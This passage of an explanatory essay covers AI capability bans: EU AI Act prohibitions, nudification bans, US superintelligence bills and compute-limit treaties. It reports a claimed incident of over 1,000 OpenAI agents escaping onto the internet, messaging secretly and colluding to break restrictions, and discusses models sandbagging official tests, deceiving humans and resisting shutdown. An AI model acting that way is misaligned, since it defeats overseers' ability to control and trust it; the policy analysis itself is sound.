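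Several elements narrow the ban further. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that a system counts as emotion recognition only if it uses biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The ban therefore covers a program that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not one that looks for resentment in employees' emails, because text isn't biometric. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a haulage firm may use a camera to detect when a driver is falling asleep. "Workplace" is broad, however, and includes recruitment and probation, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

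Employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, both exceptions are narrow. A device that helps an autistic student understand other people's expressions can qualify. General monitoring of employees for stress or burnout can't, even if the employer means well. Safety covers people's lives and health but not property, so a shop can't scan its cashiers' faces for signs that they are about to steal. Systems that qualify for an exception are still classified as high-risk under the Act.

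Readers should mostly agree on where this line falls, because it's usually easy to tell whether somebody is an employee. It is harder when one camera films staff and customers together. Under the guidelines, the shop should then make sure it doesn't track staff. The biometric element may not last as well, because language models can now infer a good deal about a person's mood from what they write. An employer may therefore be able to learn from messages what it can't legally learn from faces. Article 5 would not prevent this, though data protection law would limit it.

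### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition to check people against a watchlist in publicly accessible places, such as railway stations, with exceptions for three purposes. They may search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for someone suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of crime, provided that the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery but not pickpocketing.

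Even when a search fits an exception, the police may use the software only if the country's parliament has passed a law permitting such searches. Parliament may permit fewer searches than the Act does, or none. The police must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must approve each use in advance, and the police must limit it to the time, area and people that the case requires. In an emergency they may start immediately, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.

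Suppose police search for one abducted girl among 50,000 passengers with software that wrongly matches one face in a thousand. They will get about 50 false matches and at most one correct one. This is a good reason for another of the Act's rules, which forbids any decision with adverse legal effects on a person if it rests solely on the software's output.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. If the police save the station's video and search it the next day, they are using a high-risk system, which the Act permits with lighter conditions. A shop that scans faces for its own purposes isn't acting as the police, so this ban doesn't apply to it, though data protection law does. The ban covers only *use*, so a company may still build and sell live identification software, though it can't do this with systems made for most of the other banned practices.

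### General-purpose models: the developer sets the limit

No part of the Act, including Article 5, names any AI capability as too dangerous to build or release. A developer whose flaw-finding model exceeded the compute threshold would still have to assess and reduce the model's risks to society.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

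The safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its own model hasn't reached. It then decides which tiers are acceptable, explains why, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must not develop, release or use the model until further safeguards make the risk acceptable.

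One signatory might decide not to release any model that can break into a well-defended corporate network. Another might release such a model as long as its filters stopped nearly all malicious requests. Both could be following the Code if they justified their choices.

One reason to let developers set the limit is that a legislature writing a number into law in 2024 would probably have chosen badly. But this lets a developer decide when it must stop, even though it loses money by stopping. The main check is the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, order a developer to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Officials can block a particular model, but a developer can't look up in advance which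 test result would make them block it. In Kaplow's terms, the Act applies a standard to capabilities and leaves companies to write their own rules.

### How legislators added the nudification ban

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. They had existed for years when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made the problem much more visible. The EU's ban followed global outrage over sexual images Grok had produced of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). In January 2026, members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act. X, the social network that hosts Grok, announced restrictions, but these did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant (BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026)).

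The Commission opened an investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on online platforms. But this law covers platforms and search engines, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains, so it could deal with a tool inside X but not with a separate app. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the amendment, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law". Some governments were wary of duplicating existing EU laws. Slovenia warned against this in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected, though it supported Spain's efforts to prohibit malicious content.

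Legislators could act quickly because a suitable bill was already under discussion. On 19 November 2025, the Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly to simplify and delay parts of it. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, and its two new bans took effect on 2 December.

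The first ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A company may not sell or supply an AI system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell or supply a system that lacks adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification.

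The second case exists because of systems like Grok. Nobody had built Grok specifically to undress people, so a ban based only on purpose, like the protocol on blinding lasers, would have missed it. "Reproducible" presumably means that an inspector should be able to get such images repeatedly rather than once by chance.

In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) welcomed the planned ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final text doesn't cover cartoons, medical imaging with the patient's consent, virtual changing rooms that don't expose intimate parts, or edits that don't make an existing image more revealing. It also doesn't stop developers from giving their systems the technical ability to generate images.

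| Product | May the company supply it? |
|---|---|
| An app that undresses anyone in a photograph | No, because that is its purpose |
| An app that makes nude images of consenting adults | Yes, if it can reliably collect and show consent |
| A general image editor with no filter | No, if users can readily make such images with it |
| A general image editor with up-to-date filters, which a user tricks | Yes, if the company corrects the weakness when it finds out |
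| An image model with published weights, which a stranger retrains on pornography | Probably, if the retraining is a "significant technical modification" |

The rule for general image editors is close to a conditional permission. It is based on what the system can do, which none of the original eight bans explicitly were, but a company can still supply the system if its safeguards are good enough. Under the regulation's preamble, that depends partly on the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 might not be in 2028. This should help the ban keep up with technology, but it gives companies less certainty.

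Models with published weights are the hardest case. Removing a filter may take a skilled user a few minutes, and the regulation doesn't specify how much work makes a modification "significant". *Targeted and Ignored*, a report by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Agora Digital, calls for the rules to cover the misuse of such models, along with "gateway" sites that direct visitors to nudification tools. The Commission's consultation on draft guidelines for the new bans runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). As in 2025, the bans took effect before the guidelines were ready.

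The second new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent, and the child doesn't have to be identifiable or even real. This matters because AI tools can produce such images without a source photograph, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) points out. The law makes exceptions for police investigations and for testers who need to find out whether a system will produce the material.

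Both bans also apply to organisations that use a system to make the prohibited material. But the Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate isn't breaking Article 5. Other laws have to deal with that, such as a 2024 EU directive that requires every member state to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

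### A quick ban and a slow set of conditions

The regulation that added the two bans also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for uses such as recruitment, education and policing moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* notes that the new schedule appeared nine days before the first of these duties would have applied.

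According to the regulation, the high-risk duties were not ready because they depend on technical standards for companies to follow and national authorities to check compliance, and both were late. The ban on nudification apps needed less preparation. An inspector can recognise an app that advertises that it undresses people without a technical standard, and few legitimate businesses needed time to adjust. A conditional permission usually takes longer to start than a ban, because someone must write the conditions and train people to check them. The part of the new ban that depends on adequate safeguards may run into the same difficulty.

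Because of the delay, many high-risk systems that fall just outside Article 5 face few requirements under the AI Act for now. Without it, the call centre that analyses its customers' voices would already have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Until December 2027, the Act mainly requires it to tell customers about the software. A police force that searches recorded footage also doesn't need approval under the Act until then. Companies therefore have more to gain by arguing that their product is permitted.

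### Who can change the list

The Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year and report its findings to Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. But the Commission can't add or remove a ban itself, because changing Article 5 takes a new law. It can amend several other parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

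This division seems sensible. Moving a product into the high-risk tier costs its maker money, but banning it ends the business, and elected legislators should make that decision. The division also protects the bans, because officials under pressure from industry can't quietly remove one. The disadvantage is that adding a ban is normally slow. In 2026, a nudification ban took about six months from the first calls for it until the law was in force, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's members needed 27 months to list the Novichoks. But legislators had an unrelated bill to attach the ban to and almost nobody wanted to defend the apps, advantages that a ban on a profitable capability would not have.

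### Fines and the first months of enforcement

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the duties for high-risk systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever figure is *lower*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million, while the maker of a nudification app with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. The rule is meant to protect start-ups, but many of the worst offenders under the new ban are probably small. For them, an order to take the app off the market may matter more than the fine.

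Each country also decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a police force that misuses live facial recognition might pay no fine.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products. The AI Office handles systems that companies have built on their own general-purpose models and systems inside very large platforms. Grok on X falls into both groups. The office can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties on companies that won't cooperate. If a national authority asks the office to look into a case, the office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't.

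The enforcement record is still too short to judge the bans by. Countries were supposed to appoint their authorities and set penalties by August 2025, but some were late. The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the first bans took effect (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The nudification ban had been in force for three days by 5 December.

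The Act's prohibitions may be hard to enforce against companies outside the EU. That was the difficulty in two cases under older laws, neither of which depended on a disputed definition. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from photographs on the internet, a practice that Article 5 now also prohibits. Clearview, an American company with no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable. In October 2025, Italy's authority ordered the operator of Clothoff, a nudification app, to stop processing Italian users' data. The operator was registered in the British Virgin Islands.

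Shultz and colleagues found a similar problem when they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images visible at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that combined their biography or portrait with a link to an AI tool. Some of the other results may have been leftover search entries with no image behind them, so the figure of 50 measures exposure rather than the number of victims. The researchers conclude that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU. They recommend giving duties to the companies those sites depend on, such as app stores, payment services and web hosts, which European authorities can reach more easily.

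### Do the exceptions swallow the bans?

The academic article *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the bans into absolute and relative and describes the scope of Article 5 as limited. Digital rights campaigners criticize the limits more sharply in the case of facial recognition. They wanted a complete ban on live identification in public, which Parliament voted for in 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions. Critics argue that once a city has installed the cameras and software for the exceptions, the police will be tempted to use them for everything else.

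Defenders reply that without these exceptions there would probably have been no ban, and that each use now needs a national law and an independent decision. This reply is fairly convincing for the three listed exceptions. It's hard to object to a judge-approved search for an abducted child that ends when police find her. The reply is less convincing as an answer to worries about what the definition leaves out. The ban doesn't cover national security agencies, recorded footage or private companies, so none of these has to fit a listed exception.

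An early test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march was a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes on the Act's list, so no exception could have covered a live search. Whether the Act prohibited the Hungarian system therefore depended largely on whether it worked in "real time". The government's critics argued that police could match photographs taken at a march quickly enough for the ban to apply. The guidelines partly support this argument, because under them police can't escape the ban by introducing a short delay, but they don't specify how long a delay must be to fall outside it. A fixed threshold would have made the element easier to apply, although police could then have waited just long enough to avoid the ban.

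### Proving significant harm

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people have the opposite problem. They have few exceptions but several elements that are hard to prove. An authority that suspects a shopping app of manipulating its customers must show that the app used a manipulative technique, that this seriously impaired people's ability to decide, that they made choices they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely to. If the authority has an independent 80 per cent chance of proving each element, it has a 41 per cent chance of proving all four (0.8<sup>4</sup>). In practice the chance is somewhat higher, because evidence of harm often helps to show manipulation.

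The third element is especially hard to prove, because nobody can observe what a customer would have done without the app. The company could test different versions on different people, and may already have done so to increase sales. An authority that obtained those results would have much better evidence than one that relied on complaints.

The guidelines address some of these objections. An authority doesn't have to prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone, because the effect is enough. It can also act before anyone is hurt, because likely harm counts. One of the guidelines' examples is a talking toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the guidelines list considerations such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the victims are.

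Supporters of the harm element also argue that the ban would be far too broad without it, because nearly all advertising tries to influence decisions in ways people don't fully notice. Consumer law already deals with lesser tricks, such as false claims that an offer is about to end. This division is reasonable, but it means the AI Act's ban adds protection mainly in extreme cases, where proof matters most and a company has the most reason to contest it.

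The 2026 bans omit this element. An authority that finds a nudification app doesn't have to show that anyone was humiliated or lost a job, because the law treats making the image as the wrong. Legislators could omit the element because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a realistic nude of a person who hasn't agreed to it. The same approach would not work for persuasion or for finding software flaws, because most people who use these capabilities are doing nothing wrong.

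## Banning general capabilities: superintelligence and self-improving AI

Each of the EU's bans covers something a company might do with AI, such as undressing people in photographs. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which would ban AI systems for being too capable, regardless of how they are used.

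*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, but people use the word loosely. That same month, President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, the date that follows from Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the date of introduction as 3 September. But that day's press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats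 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

### Two definitions and six traits

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. According to Stan's summary, the first definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had a broader first definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The difference could soon matter, because a system that only matched people would meet this definition but not the later one. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president said might be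 powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning.

The bill also prohibits systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call describe five of them as the capacity to:

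- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify the system's own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to resist being shut down, which the sponsors' summary names as a dangerous capability.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. People who break the law face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the company. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

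The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. Roughly, a person is reckless when they knowingly ignore a serious risk. Suppose engineers warn an executive that the next model may be able to automate their research, and the executive orders them to train it anyway. If the engineers are right, the executive could go to prison despite having hoped they were wrong.

Separately from its permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

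### Three systems under the bill

To make the definitions easier to judge, the table applies them to a chess program, a current coding agent (a model that writes, runs and corrects programs on its own) and an imaginary model that outperforms every human expert in every field.

| Question | Chess program | Coding agent | Model that beats all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it beat people in most domains? | No, only at chess | It depends which people and which domains | Yes |
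| Could it disempower humanity? | No | Probably not | Perhaps, but nobody could safely find out |
| Does it have a precursor trait? | Probably not | Yes, by the sponsors' own account | Almost certainly |
| Did training take 10<sup>25</sup> operations? | No | Probably | Probably |
| Result | Legal | Probably banned | Banned |

The chess program should be permitted, though the words "could lead to" leave some doubt. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and AI companies have since used related trial-and-error methods to train language models. A prosecutor could argue that learning by self-play is a seventh trait if the six listed are only examples. If the list is complete, "could lead to" adds very little. The drafters could remove the doubt by defining a precursor as "any of the following". A poker program might still be prohibited, because bluffing is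 a way of deceiving humans.

Under the first definition, whether the coding agent counts as superintelligent depends on how somebody divides human thought into domains. Suppose an official lists ten domains, and the agent beats people in four of them, including programming, which isn't "most". If the official then splits programming into five domains, one for each of five programming languages, the agent beats people in eight out of fourteen and counts as superintelligent, even though its abilities haven't changed.

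The result also depends on which humans the official compares the model with. A model that writes better legal briefs than a typical adult may write worse ones than a good barrister. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, avoided this problem by describing AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That definition is clearer, but a system could be extremely dangerous long before meeting it. For example, a model that surpassed every expert in hacking, biology and persuasion would fall outside the definition if it still wrote poor novels.

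Only the third system clearly meets the first definition, and it does so only after someone has built it. Developers can't measure a model's abilities before training it, and a government may find the trained model hard to control. The list of precursors is supposed to stop developers from building such a system, so the bill's practical effect depends largely on that list.

### Would it outlaw models already in use?

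When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today.

A company's lawyer could reply that "automate" refers to the whole process of research, from choosing a question to interpreting the results, and that people still do part of this work. The trait would then appear only when people did none of it, which is far too late for the sponsors' purpose. If automating any part of research is enough, the bill would cover programs from the 2010s that adjust a model's settings automatically. American courts sometimes resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour,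 but few executives would risk 20 years in prison on the chance that a court would do so.

"Greatly accelerate" is no clearer, because people can disagree about whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "great". Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

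Some of the other traits are hard to separate from ordinary competence. Any model that can use language has the capacity to deceive, because it can write false sentences as well as true ones. People fear that a model will actually deceive its users or developers, which is a behaviour rather than a capability. Compliance with a rule against that behaviour would be difficult to test, but the rule wouldn't ban a model for being able to write a crime novel.

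If the criticism is right, the ban also makes the licence almost pointless, because nearly every model large enough to need a charter would have a forbidden trait. The sponsors seem to expect companies to take the traits out, since their summary has the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Removing the ability to do AI research would be very hard without ruining the product, because a model that can write a program to analyse hospital records can probably write one to analyse a training run.

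The sponsors reply that the law has to stop companies before they reach the danger. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points to an incident reported in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The sponsors also complain that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, but have done nothing meaningful to support that promise. If a company can lose track of today's agents for two weeks, it would be reckless to wait for superintelligence before enforcing the law. Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen.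 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

How early a law has to apply depends partly on how fast models improve. Suppose testers score a dangerous capability from 0 to 100, and the danger begins at 80. Their tests may miss up to 10 points of a model's true ability, the best models gain 5 points a month, and an agency needs four months to act. The law should then apply from a score of

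80 − 10 − (5 × 4) = 50.

If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the law should apply from 80 − 10 − 40 = 30. Models between 30 and 80 would be safe by this measure, and many would be useful, so faster progress means banning more harmless models. Nobody knows where the danger actually starts, and people who expect it at 60 would want the line lower still.

This is a good argument for drawing the line well below the danger, even if that bans some existing models, but it doesn't justify the bill's vagueness. A legislature that wants to ban today's coding agents can do so openly and debate what their users would lose, instead of leaving companies to find out in court whether their products are illegal.

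### Narrower rules on self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI. In November 2026, he said on a podcast that this "skinny bill" would be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. S. 5493 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, and Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass.

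Casar's narrower ban still needs a definition. When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. Reason notes that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

The smaller bill would probably work better if it banned a use rather than a capability. A ban on every model able to improve AI would again cover the coding agent, whereas a ban on letting AI design and train its successors without human decisions would still allow the agent to write accounting software. This narrower ban would also apply to fairly few companies with large computing clusters, where inspectors could interview staff and read experiment records.

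The difficulty is telling when people have stopped making the decisions. An engineer who uses AI to fix a few lines of code is clearly in charge. If the AI proposes 500 experiments a day and the engineer approves them all in one sitting, the engineer still makes every decision, but only formally. A law would need to specify what the engineer must understand before approving an experiment, and perhaps how many one person may approve in a day.

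A national ban would also let foreign developers continue. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a trade in which China bans RSI and the United States gives China equal access to the world's supply of computer chips. The two countries would then jointly limit the pace of frontier development. LawAI accepts that China might catch up or even take the lead, and thinks a safety agreement probably requires parity. Many American politicians would reject those terms, but without a deal like this the United States would be asking China to give up a possible advantage without offering anything in return.

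A proposal from June 2026 would replace words such as "automate" with two numerical limits, one on the share of programming code in a model's training data and one on the model's score on tests of AI research. The idea is that a model trained on little code will be bad at building other models, and the tests will show whether it is.

A developer can meet a limit on the *share* of code in its training data without reducing the *amount*. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which about 17 per cent, or 2.7 trillion, were code. If a law capped code at 5 per cent, Meta could include the same amount by enlarging the whole dataset to about 53 trillion tokens. Training a model of the same size would then take 3.4 times as much computing, which would be expensive but wouldn't stop a rich company. A limit on the total amount of code would prevent this.

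Other gaps would remain. A developer could choose better code, or train the model on mathematics and plain-English descriptions of algorithms. Developers also improve models by having them attempt programming problems and rewarding correct solutions, so the law would have to count code that the model wrote itself. And a customer with the weights could train the model on more code after release.

The limit on scores has a different weakness, because it gives developers a reason to want low scores. A company could train its model to do poorly on anything that looks like the official test while preserving the model's ability to do real research. A model might also score low on its own but do much better with more time, or with other software to organise its work. Conversely, a model could exceed the limit only because its training data happened to include the answers.

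The two limits would work better together. An agency can check the data before training and the score afterwards, and a high score from a model supposedly trained on little code would give inspectors a reason to examine the records. But even a perfectly enforced limit on code would make AI less useful for programming, which is one of the most valuable things people use it for.

### Measuring before banning

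Other members of Congress want the government to learn more before it prohibits anything. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, contains no ban. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, the bill would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. When the government tests a frontier model before release, it would have to test for this ability directly. Federal evaluators could also request a developer's internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

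Those figures could help Congress write a better ban later. "Work completed without human review" is easier to count than "automation", and several years of data would show what level is normal. The figures would also cover models that companies use only internally, which are sometimes more advanced than the ones they sell. However, the release describes only a power to request figures under testing agreements between companies and the government, and a company with alarming figures might have good reason to avoid such an agreement.

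The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is stricter. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to CongressDocket. Before deploying one, a developer would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information, including the system's data, weights and architecture. The department would study dangers such as loss of control and help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. It would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki, and send Congress a detailed plan within 360 days. A broader bill from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn includes an evaluation programme of the same name, according to her office's summary.

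The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence about as loosely as S. 5493 does. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes systems that can run for long periods on their own, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps rewrite themselves to escape human control. But a loose definition does less harm in this bill, because it only determines what officials study, not what people can be imprisoned for building.

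*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the bill of that name but points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, argues that a superintelligent system would threaten everyone even before its developer deployed it. The lack of disclosure is an especially serious gap for self-improving AI, because a company might use such a system only internally.

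The main objection to both bills is that measurement doesn't stop anything. If CAISI reported a sudden jump in automated research, Congress might need a year or more to respond. A legislature could shorten that delay by passing a ban now that takes effect when a specified measurement reaches a set level, but it would have to choose the level before seeing most of the data.

### Why a general ability is harder to define than a chemical

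General abilities come in degrees, so a ban on them is harder to define than a ban on a chemical such as sarin, which two competent laboratories will nearly always identify the same way. Models get better at research a little at a time, and nothing visible happens when one becomes dangerous. Any threshold will therefore separate two models that are almost the same. Many laws do this, including speed limits, but traffic engineers have decades of accident data to help them choose the number, while AI regulators have nothing comparable.

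A dangerous ability can also appear as a side effect. Chemists don't make sarin by accident while developing other products, but AI developers regularly get abilities they didn't specifically train for. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in 2020, to predict the next piece of text, and found that it could also translate and add two-digit numbers. Similarly, a developer who tries to make an assistant more useful to biologists may also make it more useful to bioterrorists.

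The third difficulty is that the parts of a dangerous ability are useful separately. To do AI research, a system has to read papers, write programs, plan experiments and notice mistakes. Companies sell all these abilities for other work. Some ingredients of nerve agents also have peaceful uses, but governments can watch for anyone buying large quantities of several of them. An AI company could combine four legal models, one for each task, into a system that does research no single model could do. A law that only required testing models one at a time would miss such a system, so the definition also has to cover systems of models.

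### Banning the project or the scale

Some supporters of a ban reply that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence precisely. They argue that the law can prohibit attempts to build superintelligence, or training on the scale those attempts would require.

A ban on trying to build superintelligence would work like conspiracy law, under which prosecutors can prove what people agreed to do without waiting for them to succeed. Evidence of the goal is sometimes public. Safe Superintelligence started in 2024 with superintelligence as its only declared goal, and Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. A ban would make it much harder to raise money or recruit researchers openly for this purpose. But companies could easily rename their laboratories, and one that only wanted to sell a better coding agent might build superintelligence without planning to.

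A ban based on the scale of training applies whatever anyone intends. In November 2025, other researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10<sup>22</sup>. Training Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took nearly 40 times as many operations as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models that are safe, so the treaty might permit the coding agent that S. 5493 would probably ban, but the agent's developer could not train a larger successor.

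To enforce the limit, the treaty would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a low threshold makes sense because somebody with one small hidden cluster could break the limit only very slowly. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 of them would perform 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and take roughly five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, though faster chips would shorten the time.

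Supporters often compare this to controlling nuclear weapons. Governments control enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker needs and can't easily get unnoticed, so they don't have to wait to see whether a device will explode. The comparison is helpful, but it makes compute look like a better thing to control than it is. Physics fixes how much enriched uranium a given bomb design needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing how much computing a given AI ability needs.

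The draft treaty therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, researchers could keep improving their methods until 10<sup>24</sup> operations were enough to train a superintelligence. But the ban brings back the problem of definition that the limit on scale was supposed to avoid. A technique that halves the computation needed to train a model might bring superintelligence closer, and it might also let a hospital train a small model to read X-rays. Someone would have to decide which papers researchers could write, and courts in the United States might strike down that restriction for violating free speech.

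Research is also much harder to detect than a data centre, because a few people can develop a new algorithm with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips. Governments don't yet have all the tools they would need to monitor data centres either. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that CAISI and industry build prototypes of verification technology and that a consortium coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. A treaty that relied on such technology would need it in every large data centre in the member countries.

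## Testing whether a system has crossed the line, and finding hidden breaches

A ban on an AI capability works only if somebody can tell which models have it. Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so testers have to give it tasks and infer from the results what it could do for other people, who may have better tools and more time.

The AI developers that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 agreed that they would set thresholds for severe risks and that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), written after a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, gives companies and governments advice on how to set these thresholds.

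### From a worded limit to a verdict

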